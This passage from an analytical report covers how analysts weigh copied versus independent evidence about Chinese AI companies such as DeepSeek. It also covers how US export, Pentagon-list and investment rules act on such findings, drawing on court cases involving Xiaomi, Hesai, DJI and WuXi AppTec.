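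Automated checking doesn't reliably solve this. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a framework for testing AI-written research, includes an example in which a model checks the claim that V3 cost about $5.6 million and took "2,788M" hours. The model correctly finds that the hours are a thousand times too high, but it wrongly labels the $5.6 million a community estimate missing from DeepSeek's paper. The paper gives that figure in both a table and the text. The example's final verdict still counts the model's answer as correct.

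### How much a second report should count

A short calculation shows how copied reports can mislead an analyst. Suppose the analyst starts with a 25% probability that DeepSeek has H100s that reached it illegally. Out of 100 companies in DeepSeek's position, 25 would then have such chips. A research firm reports illegal chips at 60% of the companies that have them and, by mistake, at 20% of those that don't. The report is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

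The firm names 15 of the 25 guilty companies and 15 of the 75 innocent ones. Half of the companies it names are guilty, so the analyst's belief should rise from 25% to 50%.

Now a second firm, working separately and with the same error rates, checks the 30 named companies. It names nine of the 15 guilty ones and three of the 15 innocent ones, so the probability that a company named by both firms is guilty rises to nine in 12, or 75%. But if the second firm merely copies the first, it names all 30 again. Half of them are still guilty, so the probability should stay at 50%. An analyst who mistakes the copy for a separate finding will wrongly raise it to 75%.

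The same calculation is quicker with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true)

A 25% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by three gives 1 to 1, or 50%, and multiplying by three again gives 3 to 1, or 75%. A report that only copies an earlier one multiplies the odds by one, which leaves the probability unchanged.

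SemiAnalysis's estimate reached the public through its own article, the committee's report and press release, Tom's Hardware, Claims Journal and Huot-Marchand. Someone who counted these as six separate findings, each tripling the odds, would raise their probability from 25% to 99.6%.

Most reports fall between a copy of another source and a separate finding. The officials who spoke to Reuters may have had secret intelligence, or they may have read SemiAnalysis, so multiplying the odds by two might be fairer than multiplying by three. Nvidia's denial should lower the odds only slightly, because the company would probably deny the claim whether or not it was true, so a multiplier of 0.9 seems about right.

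These steps raise a starting estimate of 25% to about 64%. They raise 10% to 38% and 50% to 84%. The multipliers are guesses too, so the range of plausible answers is wide.

### What later evidence settled

The *Nature* paper settled what R1's final training took, as far as a company's own figures can. Reuters also reported that the supplementary material acknowledged "for the first time" that DeepSeek owned A100s. This was wrong, because An and colleagues had described all 10,000 of them 13 months earlier, in August 2024.

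DeepSeek's later releases showed that R1 wasn't a fluke, but V4 Pro's eight-month lag in CAISI's tests showed that the company hadn't taken the lead.

In the January 2026 letter, Moolenaar argued that DeepSeek's "true nature" had become clear only after Nvidia helped it, and conceded that nothing public had marked it as a military contractor at the time. He cited procurement records of army units using DeepSeek's models. But the army can use open-weight models without DeepSeek's help, so the records don't show that the company works for the army.

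The H100 dispute was still open in December 2026. The committee had obtained documents from Nvidia, the most likely source for a count of DeepSeek's legal purchases, but Moolenaar's letter doesn't give one. DeepSeek doesn't publish accounts that would show its total spending. The chip estimate was nearly two years old by then, and the company may have bought or rented many more chips since, including Chinese ones.

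An assessment written at that point should separate observations from the analyst's conclusions. The probabilities below are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably put most of them ten points higher or lower.

| Question | What somebody observed or reported | Conclusion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls DeepSeek? | Ownership records | Liang Wenfeng | 95% |
| How much computing did V3's final run take? | DeepSeek's figure; an outside estimate from the model's size | 2.5–3 million chip-hours | 85% |
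| What have DeepSeek and High-Flyer spent on hardware? | One firm's estimate, with an unpublished method | $0.5–1.6 billion by January 2025 | 60% |
| Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's output? | OpenAI's account of its own customers; no published records | Yes, to some extent | 85% |
| Does DeepSeek have illegal H100s? | SemiAnalysis, unnamed officials, Nvidia's denial | More likely than not | 40–85% |

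Numerical probabilities are also harder to misread than verbal ones. Recorded Future grades its judgements with terms such as "likely" and "almost certainly", which is better than not grading them, but one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 80%. A licensing officer might refuse an application at 80% but ask for more documents at 55%.

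## How governments and investors act on the findings

The law rarely states how probable a finding must be before an official can act on it. Each kind of decision has its own test, and the tests differ in who must show what and whether a court can later examine the evidence.

| Decision | Who decides | What the decision-maker needs | Court review of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export blacklisting (Entity List) | A committee of departments led by Commerce | Reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens US security or foreign policy | Almost none |
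| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | The defence secretary | "Substantial evidence" that the company fits a legal definition | Yes |
| Takeover in the United States | A committee led by the Treasury, then the president | Credible evidence that the buyer might harm national security | Of the procedure, not of the president's finding |
| Takeover in the EU | The member state | A likely effect on security or public order | Yes, in national courts |
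| American investment in Chinese AI | The investor, then the Treasury | Knowledge of what the target company does | Only if the Treasury penalises the investor |

### The legal tests

Exporters need a licence to send almost any American technology to a company on the Entity List. Officials from several departments vote on additions, which require "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is acting against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

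In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, saying the company had helped modernise China's military through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a listed company can petition the End-User Review Committee for removal but can rarely make officials defend their evidence before a judge.

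The Pentagon's list has more detailed criteria and milder consequences. Under a law known as Section 1260H, the defence secretary must name the "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. A company qualifies if China's army or certain state bodies own it, control it or are closely associated with it, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor". A company can be a contributor by knowingly receiving help through the military planners' technology programmes, being based in a military-civil fusion zone, or advertising on a military purchasing platform.

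The June 2026 update to the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies added more than twenty parent companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). By August the list had 188 companies, according to Xiao's *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with them. From 30 June 2027 the ban will also cover their goods and services that the Pentagon gets through contractors, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

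In a foreign takeover of a US company, the companies normally file details with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can clear the deal, impose conditions or refer it to the president. Officials can ask the buyer for documents, so public records mostly help them check whether the buyer's answers are complete.

In the EU, national governments decide on foreign investments, and the Commission and other members can only comment. The Council adopted a revised screening regulation in June 2026. Under the political agreement behind it, every member state has to screen foreign investments in a set of sectors that includes AI. Messingschlager argues in China Observers that sharing information will now matter more, and that governments with unequal access to Chinese data will bring different assumptions to their discussions. A small country that has never had to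 screen an AI deal may have no staff who can read a Chinese buyer's registry entry.

### Why open sources suit this work

Officials can show a shareholder filing to an exporter, a foreign ministry or the company concerned, but they can't easily share classified intelligence with them, even though it may be stronger evidence than anything in a company registry.

Datenna's *Featured in 'Het Financieele Dagblad' (FD) Insert* (2025), the firm's translation of its own feature in a Dutch newspaper, describes a "data lineage" standard that Datenna is developing. The standard would record where each fact came from, so that allied governments could check one another's findings. It would also show when two governments that agree have both relied on Datenna, though the feature doesn't mention this use.

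Publishing findings can also lead Beijing to restrict access to the sources behind them. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions*, from 2023, attributes some of China's data restrictions directly to American think-tank reports on subjects such as the military use of civilian technology. A government that cites a Chinese tender in a public notice may cause foreigners to lose access to the website that published it.

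### Xiaomi and Luokung

Companies on the Pentagon's list can sue, so its court cases are the best public test of how officials use evidence about Chinese companies.

In January 2021 the Pentagon put the smartphone maker Xiaomi on its list of Chinese military companies under an older law, which covered companies owned by, controlled by or "affiliated with" the Chinese army or a ministry. Listing at that time barred Americans from buying a company's shares. Xiaomi and three of its shareholders sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*.

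The Pentagon defended its designation of Xiaomi as a Communist Chinese military company with a two-page memorandum, according to Thompson Hine's *Company Designated as a Communist Chinese Military Company Obtains Court Injunction* (2021). It relied on two facts, that Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G and AI and that the Chinese government had honoured the company's founder as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". Morrison Foerster's *US Court Blocks Trump-Era Designation* (2021) reports Xiaomi's reply that the award recognised private entrepreneurs for their part in economic development and that more than 500 people had received it.

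Judge Rudolph Contreras accepted this and also found that possible military uses of 5G and AI were not enough to justify the listing. Xiaomi sold civilian products and answered to its own board and controlling shareholders, and he concluded that it was "not an affiliate" of any body the law named, as quoted by the Cato Institute. He blocked the listing in March.

In May he did the same for Luokung, a mapping company, in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021). That dispute was also mainly about the meaning of "affiliated with". Later that month Xiaomi announced that the court had removed its designation, according to *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI's Pentagon listing*, a report by the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times.

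### Hesai and DJI

Hesai, based in Shanghai, makes LiDAR sensors, which use laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of a car's surroundings. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024 on a single ground, an affiliation with China's industry ministry. Hesai sued. That October the Pentagon removed it from the list and immediately put it back with four grounds. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025) goes through the evidence for Hesai's contribution to China's defence industry piece by piece:

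| Evidence | What it contained | Judge Paul Friedman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Hesai's profile on PitchBook, a commercial database | No use of the word "military" | Minimal support |
| An article on the website AZO Optics | Military uses of a laser found in some LiDAR, with no mention of Hesai | Minimal support |
| An article on the news site Defense One | Military uses of LiDAR, Hesai's growth, and a brief suggestion of a link to the defence group CETC | By far the strongest |
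| Records of two state research projects, 2017 to 2021 | Work for agencies that promote military-civil fusion | Somewhat probative |

The Pentagon's lawyer told the court that the finding rested mainly on the Defense One article. Hesai replied that its sensors were for civilian use and that neither project had been specifically military. It also argued that the Pentagon's reading of the law would make almost any business in China a military company.

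Friedman partly agreed. Nearly every product has some conceivable military use, so he required a "substantial military application". He found that LiDAR met that test, partly because a document from Hesai's side noted that sensors from Ouster, an American rival, had apparently turned up on Russian or Chinese military vehicles. He upheld the listing in July 2025.

In September he also upheld the listing of DJI, the world's largest drone maker. The main public evidence was a news article about a title, "National Enterprise Technology Center", that a Chinese planning agency had given DJI. The article described tax breaks and cash subsidies of 5 million to 15 million yuan for holders. DJI's lawyers said the company had never received any help through the title.

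### Why the results differed

An honour that Xiaomi's founder shared with more than 500 people carried no weight in court, but one that DJI shared with 1,635 other centres was enough to prove a point that the Pentagon needed. The evidence in the later cases was somewhat better, but the larger change was in the law. Section 1260H made state help with technology a ground for listing, so the Pentagon no longer had to connect that help to the army through ownership or control.

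In December 2024 Congress loosened the test again. It added "affiliated with" to Section 1260H and defined it as "in close formal or informal association", which is much broader than Contreras's reading in the Xiaomi case.

The standard of proof, "substantial evidence," is also low. It requires only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. In the Hesai ruling, Friedman described it as more than a scintilla but possibly less than a preponderance, the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. A judge can therefore uphold a listing that is probably wrong. Allies and investors who treat the Pentagon's list as confirmation of a military tie give it more weight than the courts do.

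### The appeals of August 2026

Both companies appealed, and Judge Bradley Garcia wrote both decisions for the federal appeals court in Washington.

In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the drone maker won on one argument out of four. The court let the Pentagon rely on an article saying that centres with DJI's title enjoy certain benefits, and found it reasonable to infer that DJI received them. But the Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and it had blacked out every word of that section of its report except the heading. Friedman, the lower-court judge, had filled the gap with arguments from the government's lawyers and material from other parts of the report. A court may judge an agency only on the reasons the agency gave, so Garcia sent the question back to Friedman, who can now read the classified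 version.

Four days later Hesai won a full reversal on different grounds. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) held that the Pentagon must warn a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a listing final. The court drew on earlier rulings about terrorist listings and about Ralls, a company that a president had barred from acquiring four others.

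The government had objected that a warning would give companies time to spin off assets or conceal their owners. Garcia saw no specific reason to expect this from a publicly traded company that had already been on the list. The worry is more reasonable for a small private firm, but copies of its shareholder records from before the warning would reveal a sudden change in ownership.

DJI had made a similar constitutional claim and lost, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Its lawyers argued that the label shut DJI out of its trade, which was hard to argue because the company had 90% of the world's consumer drone market. Hesai's lawyers argued that the label automatically barred the company from government contracts.

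Both companies are still on the list. The Pentagon named them again in June 2026 and gave new reasons for including DJI, among them its status as a "Single Champion", a Chinese government title that Congress had added to Section 1260H in December 2024. Even a win for DJI in the lower court wouldn't affect the June listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. The appeals court didn't decide whether the evidence against Hesai was good enough.

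News reports of these cases also need checking. The lower court in the DJI case relied only on unclassified documents, but Xiao wrote that it had relied only on secret ones. In the same article, Xiao wrote that Hesai returned to the list two months after its removal, but Hesai's lawyer, James Tysse, told Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, that it took hours.

### A misread percentage

The Pentagon's worst result came in a case involving WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for pharmaceutical companies. The Pentagon added WuXi to the list in June 2026, stating in a single published sentence that a Chinese state body indirectly owned the company and that the company had indirect ties to the army and to the agency overseeing defence science. The evidence was the kind of information found in an ordinary company profile, and *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*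 (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows what was wrong with it.

The ownership claim came from two web posts about a fund run by AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker. The Pentagon reported that the fund held 5.32% of WuXi, when in fact WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund.

A rough calculation would have caught the mistake. WuXi calculated that 5.32% of the company was worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. The fund's actual holding was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company. The judge didn't need to adopt these figures, because the posts contradicted the Pentagon.

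The claims about the army and the defence-science agency came from a Chinese ministry's table of approved drug studies. The Pentagon reported that WuXi had received approval for studies in partnership with military-linked universities and an army hospital. But the table listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as a "Third-Party Laboratory". Most of the applicants were global drug companies, and Denmark's Novo Nordisk was the one that applied to run a study at the army hospital. The University of Michigan was also an applicant, so the Pentagon's reasoning would make it a Chinese military company too.

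Software that links any two names in the same document would make this mistake thousands of times. An analyst who records a link should also record each party's role.

WuXi had met Pentagon officials in 2024 and 2025 and denied any state or military ownership, but it saw the report behind its listing only after it sued. Under the Hesai ruling, officials would have had to show WuXi the unclassified evidence before listing it, and WuXi could have corrected the percentage in a letter.

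On 7 August the judge blocked the listing while the case continues. Together, this ruling and DJI's appeal suggest that courts will accept a thin source and a debatable inference, but not a misstatement of what the source contains.

### What a wrong listing costs

American customers provided about 70% of WuXi's revenue in 2025. Within weeks of the listing, several had paused or cancelled work, and two ended or moved programmes, citing their need to keep government funding. A supplier stopped shipments, and an online marketplace for research services stopped offering WuXi's services to most customers. No law required any of this yet, but companies with federal contracts had good reason to act early.

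WuXi probably can't recover the money, because the government is generally immune from suits for damages. A customer that moves a drug programme to another laboratory is also unlikely to move it back. The court order limits the harm but can't undo it. An AI company that sells software to American businesses would be in much the same position.

Some losses after a listing have other causes, though. TRT World's *Chinese tech company lashes back at US claims* reports that Hesai's share price had dropped from about $22 to $4 in a year, but the listing was only days old at the time and can't explain the whole fall.

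Overlooking a real military supplier also does harm, but it rarely leads to a lawsuit. Court cases therefore show which companies the Pentagon listed on bad evidence, but not which ones it overlooked.

### What an investor has to know

A careful fund checks a Chinese AI company much as a licensing officer would, starting with its identity code, owners, customers and government funding. It should also check the company's other investors. The 2024 version of the Pentagon's list, for example, included IDG Capital, a private equity firm whose backers include American pension funds.

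The court cases suggest that a fund can also compare a target's publicity with the grounds for listing in Section 1260H. Companies tend to advertise their government titles, and the title "Single Champion" is a legal ground for putting a start-up on the Pentagon's list. The list doesn't in itself stop Americans from holding a company's shares, but later buyers may stay away.

American investors also have a legal duty to check what Chinese companies are developing before they invest. The Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, covers investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. It bans investment in developers of AI intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and in developers of any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, or 10^24 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. For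 models above 10^23, the investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. A deal that would otherwise only require notification is banned if the target is on the Entity List.

DeepSeek's V3 shows how an investor might apply the threshold. Training takes roughly six calculations for each active parameter and each token of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

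6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 calculations

If V3 were the only model considered, an American fund investing in DeepSeek would therefore have had to notify the Treasury, but the computing threshold wouldn't have banned the deal. The fund could make this calculation only because DeepSeek had published both numbers. If a developer kept them secret, the fund would have to ask for them and decide whether to believe the answer.

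The investor is responsible for facts it would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". The Treasury considers what questions the investor asked, what contractual guarantees it sought, whether it consulted public records and commercial databases, and whether it ignored warning signs or deliberately avoided learning the facts. A database subscription is therefore partly a legal defence, which gives investors a reason to buy one even if they doubt its accuracy.

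The rule generally exempts shares that trade on a stock exchange. An American fund can't buy a private stake in Zhipu, because Zhipu is on the Entity List, but the rule lets it buy Zhipu's shares in Hong Kong.

In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and extended it to hypersonic systems, high-performance computing and more countries. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new regulations. The law also lets it publish a database of companies that fall under the programme. Investors could use the database to confirm that a company is covered, but it need not be complete, so they could not assume that an unlisted company is exempt.

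### Where official figures have stopped

Investors also follow the Chinese economy, and some of the official data series they relied on have stopped or changed. In 2023 China suspended its youth unemployment figures after record highs, then resumed them excluding students. *China's missing public data*, Gao's report for the data-research company Neudata, lists alternative datasets for land sales, unemployment and foreign investment, mostly from local providers.

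A substitute for a discontinued official statistic is easiest to trust if the two overlap for a few years. Suppose an investor uses online job advertisements to track unemployment, and the two moved together from 2018 to 2023. Once the official series stops, the investor can't tell whether a fall in advertisements means fewer jobs or employers moving to a different website. Judging an AI start-up by its vacancies has the same problem. Local data providers are also subject to Chinese data laws, so a regulator can cut off the substitute too.

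### How incentives can tilt a reading

A vendor earns more if its product seems fast and indispensable. According to Datenna's newspaper feature, officials can now get a complete risk dossier within minutes for licence reviews that used to take months, and an official still makes the final decision. That could be an improvement if the official uses the saved time to read the cited documents. Anyone who had read the WuXi posts carefully would have seen the mistake.

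Officials are more likely to get into trouble for missing a military supplier than for listing a harmless company, because a wrong listing hurts the company rather than the officials. The deputy defence secretary told Congress in October 2025 that WuXi belonged on the list, but the Pentagon's report justifying this is dated 29 May 2026. Officials may have had an earlier draft, but all the report's misreadings favoured the conclusion they had already given Congress. Diplomacy can also lead officials to relax restrictions, as when Washington suspended its rule on affiliates after trade talks.

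An investor who wants a deal has a reason to stop looking once the due diligence seems good enough, while a competitor or a short seller, who profits if the share price falls, has a reason to keep looking for problems. Hesai accused its critics of running a smear campaign for commercial advantage, but didn't prove this in public. Readers of a damaging report on a listed company still have reason to ask who paid for it.

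The companies' lawyers are interested parties too. DJI's lawyer told Todd that the drone maker has strict policies against combat use of its products, but those policies aren't evidence of who uses the products.

### Contracts with the monitoring firms

Vendors name their government customers more readily than they publish the contracts. Datenna opened an American subsidiary in 2023, and its head of US operations told Axios that it focused on government clients there. American agencies report most contract awards on the public website USAspending.gov, so anyone can look up a vendor's customers and the award amounts. But agencies often buy software through resellers, so a search for the vendor can miss some of its sales. A contract also doesn't show that any official relied on the product for a decision.

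Vendors also reach policymakers through think tanks. Datenna (2026) announced in January that analysts at two in Washington, the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, would get its data on procurement, company networks and risk labels. The data may well improve the analysts' work, but an official who finds the same claim in a think-tank report and a Datenna profile may be counting one source twice.

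### Proposals for a public monitor

Governments could instead collect and publish this information themselves. In 2020 CSET researchers proposed a national centre for science and technology analysis that would work from open sources. Members of Congress have proposed a public translation centre modelled on the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated foreign media for the US government during the Cold War. Public access to its successor's translations ended in 2013. In its 2025 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended merging export controls, sanctions and related work into a single agency. That would bring together the people who use the evidence, but it wouldn't give outsiders a new source.

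In Europe, the shared archives that Messingschlager proposes would be a public source of this kind. Van Etten prefers long-term contracts for European vendors. At one conference he counted a hundred data-intelligence companies, of which about ninety were American and only his own was from the EU. His company would benefit from such contracts, but his concern about relying on foreign suppliers is reasonable, and it also applies to an American agency that relies on a Dutch supplier.

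The main practical objection to a public body is cost. It would have to collect many millions of records that vendors already hold, and keep collecting them as Chinese websites close. It could buy the records instead, but it would still depend on the vendors and might not have the right to publish them. A cheaper body could only check samples of the vendors' work, which nobody does publicly for Chinese company data. It could start with the few hundred companies that governments have already blacklisted.

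### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

A public monitor could also do harm by treating researchers' backgrounds as evidence. Tracking their degrees and co-authors helps show where a laboratory's staff come from, but it also flags people with ordinary academic careers.

The US Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics, many of them of Chinese origin, over undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. They charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later because they could no longer meet their burden of proof. The department ended the initiative in February 2022 and acknowledged that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

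That case collapsed because criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a risk label in a database doesn't have to meet that standard. A university might turn down an applicant because of a label, and the applicant would probably never learn that it existed. A public monitor could make this less likely by publishing findings only about institutions, and by giving anyone it names the rights that Hesai won, to see the evidence and respond before it does so.
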